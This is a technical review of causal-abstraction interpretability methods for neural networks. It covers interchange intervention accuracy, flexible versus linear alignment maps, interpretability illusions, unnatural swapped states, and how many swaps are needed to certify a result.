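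- At every layer and for every possible answer, some state of the layer makes the network give that answer. Language models with large vocabularies can violate this in theory but rarely seem to in practice.
- The network is large enough for each variable to have its own unit, in the order in which the causal model computes them, with at least one spare unit per layer.
- The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

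Because of the last assumption, the theorem doesn't cover networks that fail at the task. The evidence about those comes from experiments.

The proof constructs a suitable map. For the network that adds three numbers, suppose the hypothesis is again that it first adds the first two. The map gives each state from an ordinary run a code in which each coordinate has a value unique to that state. This is possible because the states can be put in a list, while there are too many real numbers to list. The coordinate for the intermediate sum therefore identifies the whole input. For 4, 5, 6 it might be 0.7312, and a translation table records that 0.7312 means the first two numbers sum to 9.

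Copying this coordinate into the run on 1, 3, 5 creates a mixed code that no ordinary run produces, so the map can still assign any unused state to it. The mixed code identifies both inputs, which together determine the causal model's prediction of 14. We therefore define φ⁻¹ to return a state that makes the network output 14. Such a state exists by the third assumption. Small changes to it don't affect the answer, so there are enough such states to give every mixed code its own.

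With these definitions every swap succeeds, but the map does the adding. It selects a state for the answer 14, and the network only turns that state into 14. The same method would confirm that the network adds the last two numbers first, or that it follows any other procedure that gives the right answers.

The construction needs complete information about the network and all its inputs. It doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a map, or that a map learned on some inputs would work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting and run experiments to see how much of the problem remains in practice.

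### The equality task

The first experiments used a version of the equality task in which each of the four objects is a list of four random numbers. A network with three layers of 16 units decides whether the two pairs are either both equal or both unequal. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a rotation, and a reversible neural network (RevNet), which becomes more flexible with more layers or units. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 others.

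For the causal model with two equality variables, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer of the trained network than in the earlier layers. A ten-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect IIA in all three layers, so the low score with rotations does not establish that the variables disappear in the third layer.

The most flexible RevNet also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. The test inputs were new, because random lists of numbers practically never repeat, so the map hadn't simply memorized its training data. It had more likely learned to compare the objects itself. Random weights scramble the input but preserve most of the information in it, so a flexible map can recover the objects, compare them and return a state that leads to the desired answer. Testing on new inputs of the same kind won't reveal that the map, rather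 than the network, is making the comparison.

For one causal model, IIA stayed at about 50% on the trained network with all three kinds of map. The model's only variable is the first object itself, and the output rule does all the comparing. The theorem suggests that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why they didn't find it. The RevNet's IIA on its own training swaps exceeded 99% when there were only 1,000 of them, but stayed below 55% with the full 1.28 million. The RevNet could memorize the small set but had too little capacity for the large one.

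The trained network also makes the first object hard to recover, because training nearly erased the differences between inputs that don't matter for the task. In samples of 1.28 million inputs, no two inputs produced the same state, so the information was still there. But in the third layer, the closest states with different values of the equality variables were about 45 times as far apart as the closest states with the same values. For the raw inputs, the ratio was less than 2.

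### Networks with a known formula

In those experiments, nobody knew for certain which causal model the trained network followed. Sutter and colleagues also built a case where they did know, using two formulas that always have the same result:

(a and b) or (b and c),

b and (a or c).

Each letter stands for whether two objects are equal. The researchers trained one network to hold the two bracketed parts of the first formula in its second layer, and another to hold the two parts of the second formula, "b" and "a or c", in its second layer. They ran swaps during training and adjusted the weights until the swaps had the intended effects.

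With rotations in the second layer, the right formula had an IIA close to 100% in both networks, while the other formula scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With the flexible RevNet maps, both formulas scored almost perfectly in both networks, so IIA no longer distinguished the right formula from the other one.

### The name task

The remaining experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published snapshots from different stages of training. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The causal model has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. The researchers fitted maps to the middle layer of models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger ones learned the task.

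With flexible RevNets, IIA was perfect or nearly perfect on untrained models of all four sizes. The two smaller models could still be matched with the causal model after training, but less well than before. This drop is surprising if IIA measures whether a model has learned the variable. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of such small models become very similar to each other late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the information it needs. If so, the score depended on how easily the map could extract the names, not on how the model used them.

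In snapshots taken during training, the largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A RevNet with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA in every snapshot, including the one from before the first step. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The IIA of rotations, which are linear maps, rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end. It sometimes exceeded that accuracy, so even a rotation may contribute something to solving the task. Sutter and colleagues say the result intuitively favors linear maps, but they can't formally justify this.

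Failed searches were also hard to interpret. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's training error barely moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly dropped. The search took about 7,800 steps, so a researcher who stopped at 5,000 would have reported that no alignment exists. When the team repeated the experiment on five other versions of the largest model, the search failed on one that had learned the task, probably because the team hadn't tuned the search well enough.

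### New names

In these experiments no sentence appeared in both the training and the test data, but the same names did. For the 410-million-parameter model, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test with names that the map had never encountered:

| Model | Map | IIA with familiar names | IIA with new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | RevNet | nearly perfect | low, no alignment found |
| Fully trained | RevNet | nearly perfect | perfect |
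| Fully trained | Rotation | nearly perfect | reasonably high |

In their main discussion, Sutter and colleagues mention only that the learned map fails on new names. Their appendix shows that it fails only for the untrained model, which makes the result much more encouraging. With familiar names, the RevNet's score was about the same whether or not the model could do the task, but with new names it was higher for the model that could.

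A plausible explanation is that random weights give each name an unrelated pattern of activations, so the map had to learn the names one by one. The trained model seems to represent the order of the names regardless of which names they are. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a linear alignment learned on US names still worked on Chinese ones.

The evidence is limited to one model size and one change of vocabulary. Testing the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters on new names would be useful, because they have learned a lot about language but not this task.

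### What a failure on new inputs means

The untrained model processes new names with the same random weights as old ones. It never had a mechanism for the task that could break down when the names changed, so the low score is evidence about the alignment. When a frozen alignment fails on new prompts, the network may have stopped using the variable, moved it to another subspace, or never represented it.

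Relearning the alignment doesn't show which of these happened if the map is flexible. If a researcher fitted a second RevNet on prompts with the new names and tested it on other prompts with the same names, it would probably succeed on the untrained model, as it did with the original names, and the variable would appear to have moved. The test prompts also need to contain names that weren't used to fit the RevNet.

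For a single new input, it's best to rule out memorization before the input arrives. Researchers can hold out whole groups of familiar inputs, such as certain names, cities or topics, fit the alignment on the rest, and require a high IIA on the held-out groups. If the alignment passes, a later failure is more likely to reflect a change in the network, though the new input may also differ more from the training data than the held-out groups did.

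This precaution doesn't help if the map has learned the task itself, as the RevNet apparently did with the random equality network. Such a map can falsely pass on new inputs as long as its own calculation is valid for them. Researchers can detect this by running the same search on an untrained network and checking whether it also succeeds there.

### Variables that always agree

New inputs can also reveal an error unrelated to flexible maps. Two variables may agree on every familiar input, as in the earlier three-bit example, so swaps can't show which one the network uses. A simpler case is a network that copies two input bits, x1 and x2, into separate hidden units, then outputs the first unit's value and ignores the second. The only familiar inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

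On these inputs, the incorrect claim that the first unit holds x2 passes every swap, and so does the correct claim that it holds x1. The test still shows which unit matters, because swapping the second unit never changes the output.

The new input (1, 0) distinguishes the two claims. The false claim scores 0% when this input is the source and 100% when it is the base. Unlike in the three-bit example, where only swaps could expose the error, running the network on (1, 0) without a swap would be enough, because the network outputs 1 and the false claim predicts 0.

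One could reply that no method could do better. For any network, we can construct a second one that has the same internal states and outputs on every tested input but differs on some other input. For example, we could add an extra input number that has no effect up to 1,000 but adds 1 to every internal value when it is larger. Tests that only use numbers below 1,000 can't distinguish the two networks. Any conclusion about new inputs therefore rests on some assumption about networks, for instance that they rarely contain special cases like this.

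Another reply is to say that the unit holds x2 as long as x1 and x2 are equal. With this condition, all the explanation's predictions are correct, but it is still wrong about which bit causes the output, so it is a poor account of the mechanism even for the inputs it covers. The condition does help in deciding whether to rely on the explanation, because anyone can see without running the network that (1, 0) violates it. But somebody first has to notice that the two variables always agree, and ordinary text contains a great many pairs of properties that nearly always occur together.

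In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat a match with a causal model as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a network implements that model.

### Restricting the map

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard respond to the theorem by comparing it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, practically any physical object implements any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this consequence for unrestricted maps. Such a map gives complete control over the network in terms of the causal model, and they are willing to call that implementation.

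However, they don't think every implementation explains something. People who want an explanation have seen only a small sample of what the network does and want to know what it will do in other cases, or after further training. The task is usually open-ended too. If the alignment relies on states that are foreign to how the network works, there is little reason to expect it to hold on untested inputs.

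They also emphasize that the required maps are hard to find, since even RevNets with many layers couldn't learn them. This is true for the causal model whose variable is the first object. But RevNets did learn maps for the two equality variables and for the order of names, including on untrained networks, so the difficulty of the search only partly prevents high scores on networks that cannot do the task.

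Requiring an explanation to hold on new inputs seems right, but that requirement makes it harder to use swaps to detect changes in the network's mechanism. If an alignment fails on a new input, it may never have been a good explanation, or the network may have switched to another mechanism, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Researchers need some new inputs to establish that the alignment generalizes and different ones to find out where it stops applying.

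The case for linear maps is that later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction, so a linear map is more likely to match something the network uses. But some small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols store each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. A linear search would miss the position, leading to the false conclusion that the network doesn't store it. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the appropriate restriction to vary by type of network and task, and Sutter and colleagues also recommend deciding case by case.

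### Controls

Running the same search on an untrained network is a simple control. In the name task, it would have immediately revealed the problem with the flexible RevNets, while the rotations would have fared much better. Wu and colleagues used a LLaMA with random weights for the same purpose. But one can't simply subtract the untrained network's score from the trained one's. For the two smallest Pythia models, the difference would be negative, because training made their states harder to decode with the map.

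Another control comes from research on probes, the classifiers that read variables from activations. Probes raise the same concern because a powerful one can memorize the answers. To measure this, researchers train the probe on arbitrary labels that the network is unlikely to represent. The equivalent control for swaps is to search for a meaningless variable using the same amount of data. If that search succeeds, success with the real variable is weak evidence that the network represents it.

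Linear maps need controls too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation can link unrelated directions and still pass on held-out data. In one of their experiments, swaps in a two-dimensional subspace of Llama-3.1-8B changed the tens digit of a sum as if the subspace held the carry. When they deleted the subspace, the model still added with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 99.1% before the deletion and an average of 99.1% after deleting random subspaces of the same size. Evidently, the model hardly needs this subspace for addition. They caution that language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model normally ignores it.

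## Swaps that put a network into states it does not reach by itself

Both parts of a swapped state come from real runs, but the combination may not occur on any input. The network's response to it can then be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to the variable. This matters most for swaps between a new input and familiar ones.

### How a swap mixes two states

In a distributed alignment search (DAS) swap, the part of the activation vector inside the aligned subspace comes from the source, and the rest comes from the base. Suppose a site has two activations, and the states it reaches fill a disc of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the disc, but a swap that takes the first activation from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from the center.

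Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use this example and prove that the problem is very general. Swapping single coordinates is guaranteed to produce natural states only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values also occurs naturally. If the natural states form a convex shape, which has no dents or holes, that shape must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. DAS rotates the axes, but the states would still have to form a box along the new ones.

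Copying a whole layer at every token avoids mixing the two inputs, but the run then continues as the source's run, so the test can't isolate a variable. Copying the whole state of only some tokens still mixes the inputs, because the other tokens keep their states from the base input. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found a case in Pythia-410m where copying the states of two words moved the model's answer about 20% further than replacing the entire sentence did.

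The risk of creating such states probably grows when one of the two inputs in a swap is unfamiliar. Suppose that on familiar inputs two activations each lie between 0 and 1, in every combination, so swaps between these inputs never create a new combination. An unfamiliar input produces the state (2, 2). Swapping one activation between this state and (0, 0) gives (2, 0) or (0, 2), which neither kind of input produces by itself. The higher risk is an inference, because Grant and colleagues didn't compare swaps involving familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) provides some indirect support. It cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that the measured effect of a swap includes interactions between the two states, which grow with the distance between the states.

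### How far common methods stray

Grant and colleagues checked three methods on language models. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the average difference between two groups of states to a given state. The second replaces a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third is Boundless DAS, which they applied to Alpaca on the price task.

Grant and colleagues compared altered states with natural ones mainly by the earth mover's distance (EMD), the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. They used the distance between natural states as a baseline, and all three methods produced larger distances. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods or the claims based on them, because the network may not react to the difference.

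### Harmless and harmful mixtures

A departure from the natural states is harmless if it does not affect the later computation. In the simplest case, the next layer multiplies the state h by a weight matrix W, and the departure v satisfies Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the layer's result is the same. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to everything the rest of the network computes.

One of their harmless cases is a subspace from which the later layers read only the sign. Suppose, for example, that a site has two activations, a and c. The sign of a records whether the variable is true, and on every input c equals the absolute value of a. The natural states (a, c) are (1, 1), (−1, 1), (2, 2), (−2, 2) and so on. Copying a from (2, 2) into (−1, 1) gives (2, 1), which no input produces. But if the later layers use only the sign of a, the network continues exactly as it would from (1, 1), so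 the swap is a fair test.

For a harmful case, Grant and colleagues built a small network in which four activations feed three units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "A" if the sum of the units is positive and "B" otherwise. Class A inputs produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with sums of 0.25 and 0.5. Class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), with sums of 0. The third unit is inactive on all four.

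The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which u₁ and u₂ are 0 and u₃ is 0.5. The network now answers "A", as the researcher would expect, but only because of u₃, which plays no part in recognizing real A inputs. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. With the second B state, the same addition activates u₁, which does respond to some real A inputs. The network answers "A" both times, so the answer doesn't show which unit produced it.

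The third unit matters if the claim is about how the network normally recognizes class A, but not if the claim is only that adding the vector makes the network answer "A".

Grant and colleagues suggest moving altered states back to the nearest mixture of natural ones. Here that turns the first altered state into (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the third unit switches off, and the answer returns to "B". They take this as confirmation that the effect was spurious. However, the corrected state is also unnatural. It is exactly the average of the two A states, yet the network doesn't classify it as "A".

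A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes, so a swap that looks harmless in one run can fail in another. In an extended version of the network, a context signal of 0.9 switches the altered run to a third class, although the same signal wouldn't change the answer for any natural state.

### A penalty for unnatural states

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of the alignment. For each swap, they collect natural states with the variable values that the swapped state is supposed to have, and average them. The penalty grows with the distance between the swapped state and this average, measured within the variable's subspace. The total is

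L = L_DAS + ε · L_penalty,

where ε sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty was tested on an artificial problem with ten classes. On classes held out from fitting the alignment, the earth mover's distance (EMD) was 0.032 with ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS) and 0.007 with the penalty. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was above 99% either way. In a harder test, where alignments fitted on four classes were applied to four others with different spacing, the penalty improved IIA. Across 30 alignments, those with a larger EMD in training tended to have a lower IIA on the new classes, and EMD explained 73% of the variation in IIA. So less divergence may help an alignment carry over to new inputs, at least in toy problems.

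The penalty also reduced divergence on Alpaca's price task without lowering accuracy. But Grant and colleagues note that the penalty applies to harmless and harmful divergence alike, and that they have no reliable way to tell them apart.

### A direction that works only when someone swaps it

Researchers had already argued about one version of this problem, in which a swap succeeds by combining two directions that play no role on their own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. One direction, called disconnected, varies with the input but has no effect on later parts of the network. The other, called dormant, could change the output but doesn't vary with the input.

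Their minimal example is a network that copies a number. It turns the input x into three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and computes the output as

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x.

Activation h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the input's value to the output. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Swapping only h₁ or only h₂ leaves the output at 1.

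Now swap along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between the two states is (4, 0, 4), and its part along the diagonal is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the base gives (3, 2, 1), so

y = 0 · 3 + 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5.

The swap succeeds for any two numbers, so IIA is 100%. It works by using the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero, which no input does. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the direction seems to carry the input to the output, while in an ordinary run h₃ does.

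They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task, where the variable was the position of the repeated name. They used DAS to search for a single direction in each of two places. The first was an MLP (a block that processes each token separately) that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The second was the residual stream, the running total to which all blocks add their results. The MLP has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations do not affect its output.

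The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers copied | Reduction in preference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
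| Whole residual stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that the following weights ignore, and copying the whole state has no such effect. In the residual stream, all three swaps work. (No direction there is ignored by everything that follows, so the researchers removed the part ignored by the three attention heads that matter most for the task.)

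Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two blocks exchanging information about a variable. They even found one with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They advise searching in the residual stream and using more than the effect on the output to check the result.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that networks spread information over many directions and that later weights ignore some of these, so even a faithful direction will usually have an ignored part.

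They demonstrate this on the copying network by applying the check to h₃, the direction (0, 0, 1), which both sides regard as faithful. Its component (0, −0.4, 0.8) does not affect the output, since 2 · (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Swapping along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject h₃.

That number depends on whether the remainder, which has a length of only 0.45, is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues leave it as it is. Makelov and colleagues rescale it, which makes the output 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would increase the discrepancy, but it removes it. The check still can't expose the illusion in this network, because the illusory diagonal also gives 5 with rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the faithful direction's output. The reply's main point therefore still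 holds.

The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues argue that DAS found nothing in the MLP, because the IIA was only 4.2% on a task that GPT-2 gets right more than 90% of the time. They also note that a large reduction in preference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure on the grounds that several blocks often contribute to one signal, so three such effects together could change the answer.

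The researchers had also reported illusory directions for facts. Swaps along these directions often changed the network's answer and could, for instance, make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But the researchers fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so Wu and colleagues object that it would probably not work for any other fact.

Both sides find a direction for the name's position in the residual stream, with an IIA of 70% to 75%. They disagree about how common the problem is, and about whether a direction that works through an ignored part is an error or a discovery about distributed representations. For a claim about new inputs, it's more useful to ask whether the network uses the pathway when nobody intervenes. The copying network doesn't use its dormant unit without an intervention.

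Two studies from late 2026 clarify when the problem arises. Tanyel and Ayvaz approximate the effect of a swap along a direction d (of length 1) as

effect(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ),

where Δ is the difference between the source and base states, and w says how strongly the output reacts to each activation. Copying the whole state has the effect w · Δ. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), the input changes only the first activation and the output reads only the second, so copying the whole state does nothing. The diagonal still has an effect of 0.71 · 0.71 = 0.5, which is the illusion in two dimensions.

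Ordinary DAS training keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favors combinations that the network does not reach by itself. Across fourteen models, swapping the learned direction at the last state before the output had a larger effect than swapping the whole state on almost all tasks. Training DAS to match the natural effect removed most of the excess. But an excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong, because swapping the residual stream direction in GPT-2 also has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, and both sides accept that direction.

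Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' answers stayed the same. Switching the pathways off showed which swaps depended on them. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", and the pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the successful DAS swaps went mainly through the pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. So if an idle pathway exists, DAS may well find it, but the experiment can't show how often such pathways exist in ordinary models.

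### False alarms and false passes on a new input

Both errors could arise at the site with activations a and c. Suppose the familiar inputs all have c = 1, so their states are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), while the new inputs have c = 2. Swaps among familiar inputs produce only natural states, so the alignment can pass every test that uses only those inputs. A swap between a familiar and a new input always produces a mismatched state, such as (2, 1) or (1, 2).

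Suppose some later unit is active only when c differs from the size of a, so it is inactive on every natural state, familiar or new. If this unit pushes the answer toward "false", every swap whose source is a new input on which the variable is true will fail. The swap itself causes this false alarm, since the sign of a still carries the variable and the network still reads it.

Suppose the network reads the variable from site a on familiar inputs but from a backup location on new ones. Site a still holds the variable on the new inputs, but the network does not use it. If the mismatch unit switches the network back to reading a, every swap between a familiar and a new input succeeds in both directions, which gives a false pass. Testing both directions exposed the false pass in the earlier example with a blank site, because it occurred only when the new input was the base, but it does not expose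 this one.

Swaps between two new inputs give the correct result in both cases, because they produce only states the network reaches by itself. They succeed in the first case, but in the second they have no effect and so fail whenever the two inputs have different values of the variable. They can still miss a false claim that swaps with familiar inputs expose, as in the three-bit example, so a careful test needs both kinds.

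### Checks on the swap itself

The simplest check pairs the new input with a familiar one that has the same value of the variable. The causal model predicts that the swap won't change the output, so any change comes from something other than the variable's value. In the false-alarm example, copying the new input's state into a familiar run where the variable is also true gives (2, 1) and the answer "false", which reveals the problem. The check can't detect a false pass, because an idle pathway that pushes toward the predicted answer would leave the output unchanged. Passing the check is also no evidence for the alignment, as with the English-speaking cities.

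If there is only one new input, researchers can sometimes write a second one to pair with it. Grant and colleagues did something similar for Alpaca, generating a matching prompt for each swap because the dataset contained few natural states with the required values. For a new price prompt, researchers could change only the price, moving it to the other side of the lower bound. Swaps between these two prompts should mix their states less than swaps with an unrelated familiar prompt. The second prompt's own state also shows roughly what state a successful swap should produce.

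Measuring how far a swapped state is from the natural ones is easy but much less informative. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags states beyond a fixed distance and labels them harmful if they noticeably change the output. But a successful swap is supposed to change the output, so this rule would label many valid swaps harmful. In the copying network, the faithful swap ends farther from the natural states than the illusory one does. It ends at (1, 0, 5), 2.83 from the nearest natural state, while the illusory swap ends at (3, 2, 1), 2.45 away.

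Liu and Chen found the same pattern in their planted pathways when they tried to pick out the successful swaps that depended on a pathway by their distance to the nearest natural state. The area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance, was 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. The misleading swaps were often closer to natural states than the genuine ones, so a small distance is not enough to trust a swap. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its altered states stayed within the model's normal variation, but its better evidence is that changes of similar size at other tokens didn't have the same effect.

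Copying the whole state at the same site tests whether the site has any effect without a learned direction. If swapping the subspace changes the answer but swapping the whole state doesn't, as in GPT-2's MLP, the subspace result is suspect. This comparison wouldn't have helped with the copying network, where both swaps give 5. It is also harder to interpret when the site holds several variables, because swapping the whole state changes all of them at once.

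In their own test, Liu and Chen record each later neuron's activity range in natural runs that end in the same answer, then repeat the swap with those neurons held within their ranges. If much of the model's preference for the answer disappears, the swap relied on unusual activity. The test identified the misleading successes with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

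In models without planted pathways, the test flagged at most 0.8% of the successful standard swaps. This is reassuring about unusual activity in single neurons but not about unusual combinations, because the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases that involved only those. For a new kind of input, the ranges would also have to cover activity from unswapped runs on such inputs. Otherwise the test could suppress activity that is normal there and falsely report a problem.

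Researchers can take some precautions before the new input arrives. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in GPT-2 with an added penalty for unusual later activity. The share of successes that went mainly through pathways visible in single neurons fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead looks for subspaces whose contents depend on each other as little as possible, so that one can recombine them more freely. This fits Grant and colleagues' proof that swaps are safe when all combinations occur. But the independence holds only for the inputs used to find the subspaces, and a new kind of input may change several of them together.

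## How many swaps a verdict needs, and which inputs cannot be tested

Each swap either succeeds or fails, so a new input's score depends partly on which partners the researcher happens to draw. Basic statistics shows that a modest number of swaps is enough. For many inputs, the bigger obstacle is that no valid swap exists.

### What a score estimates

Studies of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) usually report a percentage without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the percentage as an estimate of an average over all the swaps that the researcher could have drawn, and calculates how far off it might be. The target is

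θ = the expected value of Y(x, i), with the input x drawn from a distribution D and the intervention i drawn from a distribution Π.

Y can be any score between 0 and 1. For IIA, Y is 1 if the swap succeeds and 0 if it fails. D and Π together replace P in the earlier definition of IIA, and the researcher has to state both. Two people who test the same alignment on the same network can get different values of θ just by choosing different swaps.

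### Fixed and open-ended numbers of swaps

Suppose the researcher decides on the number of swaps, n, in advance and draws them independently. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured average then lies within

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of θ with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The formula holds however the scores vary, which makes it pessimistic when they hardly vary at all.

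If every swap succeeds, far fewer are needed, and the exact number is easy to calculate. An alignment with a true success rate just under 95% passes n swaps in a row with probability of about 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So 59 successes out of 59 support a success rate of at least 95%. A researcher willing to accept one failure has to plan for 93 swaps.

The researcher also has to stick to the plan. They might intend to stop after 59 swaps if none fail, but continue to 93 if exactly one does. Each rule alone has an error rate just under 5%. A researcher who used both would approve an alignment with a true success rate just under 95% about 7.5% of the time, and every further look at the results would raise that error rate.

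Asiaee's solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain θ with 95% probability, no matter how often the researcher looks or when they stop. A simple version applies Hoeffding's inequality after every swap, with an error allowance of 6δ/(π²n²) after swap n, so that the allowances add up to δ. This version's intervals are very wide.

Asiaee's other version is based on betting and gives much narrower ones. For each possible failure rate m, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against m. After each swap, their money changes by the factor

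1 + λ(Z − m),

where Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The size of the bet, λ, lies between −½ and ½ and depends only on earlier results. If m is the true failure rate, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Once they do reach 20 dollars, the researcher can therefore reject m. With m = 10% and the largest permitted bet, each success multiplies the money by 1.05, so it takes 62 successes in a row to get there. Asiaee's betting rule starts with smaller bets and needs 64.

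The table shows how many swaps it takes to certify a success rate if none fail. The figures for stopping at any time are Asiaee's results for an exact copy of a network.

| Method | At least 90% | At least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, number fixed in advance | 29 | 59 |
| Hoeffding, number fixed in advance | 185 | 738 |
| Betting, stopping at any time | 64 | 125 |
| Hoeffding, stopping at any time | 889 | 4,172 |

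### Results on handwritten digits

Asiaee tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST with over 98% accuracy. The causal models are smaller versions of the network itself, most of which keep 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in its second hidden layer, so their variables have no meaning for people. Each test sets some randomly chosen units, in both the network and the smaller version, to the values they take on a second image. The test succeeds if the two then give the same digit.

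The results depend heavily on how many units each swap replaces. When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the best smaller version agreed with the network in 69% of 5,000 tests, and no smaller version was certified at 90%. When the chance was 10%, the same version agreed in 99% of tests. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify it at 90%, while Hoeffding's needed 1,141. Even an exact copy needs 64 tests with the betting method, so all 64 must have succeeded.

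Certification takes many more tests when the true rate is close to the threshold. Another version, with an estimated success rate of 91.7%, needed 4,725 tests with the betting method, and Hoeffding's method still hadn't certified it after 10,000.

The 99% may also be less impressive than it sounds. With only a tenth of the units replaced, the network probably still recognizes the original image in most tests, so a smaller version could agree with it without responding to the swaps correctly. A separate score for swaps that change the network's answer would show whether this happened.

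On the name task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee copied the states of 13 attention heads from a normal prompt into an altered one, which restored about 97% of the model's preference for the right name. The betting method needed 102 samples to certify a recovery of at least 90%, while Hoeffding's method needed 1,875.

### Concentrating on likely failures

Researchers often want to spend their swaps where they expect failures. A plain average would then be too low, because the sample contains too many hard cases. Asiaee corrects for this by drawing a share 1 − α of the swaps from Π and the rest from a distribution that favors suspicious ones, then multiplying each result by the weight

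w = (probability of this swap under Π) / (probability with which the researcher drew it).

For example, let α be 0.3 and suppose that suspicious swaps make up 1% of Π. If all the extra draws are suspicious swaps, the researcher draws a suspicious swap 30.7% of the time. The result of each suspicious swap gets a weight of about 0.03, and every other result gets 1.43. These weights make the average correct in expectation, and no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α).

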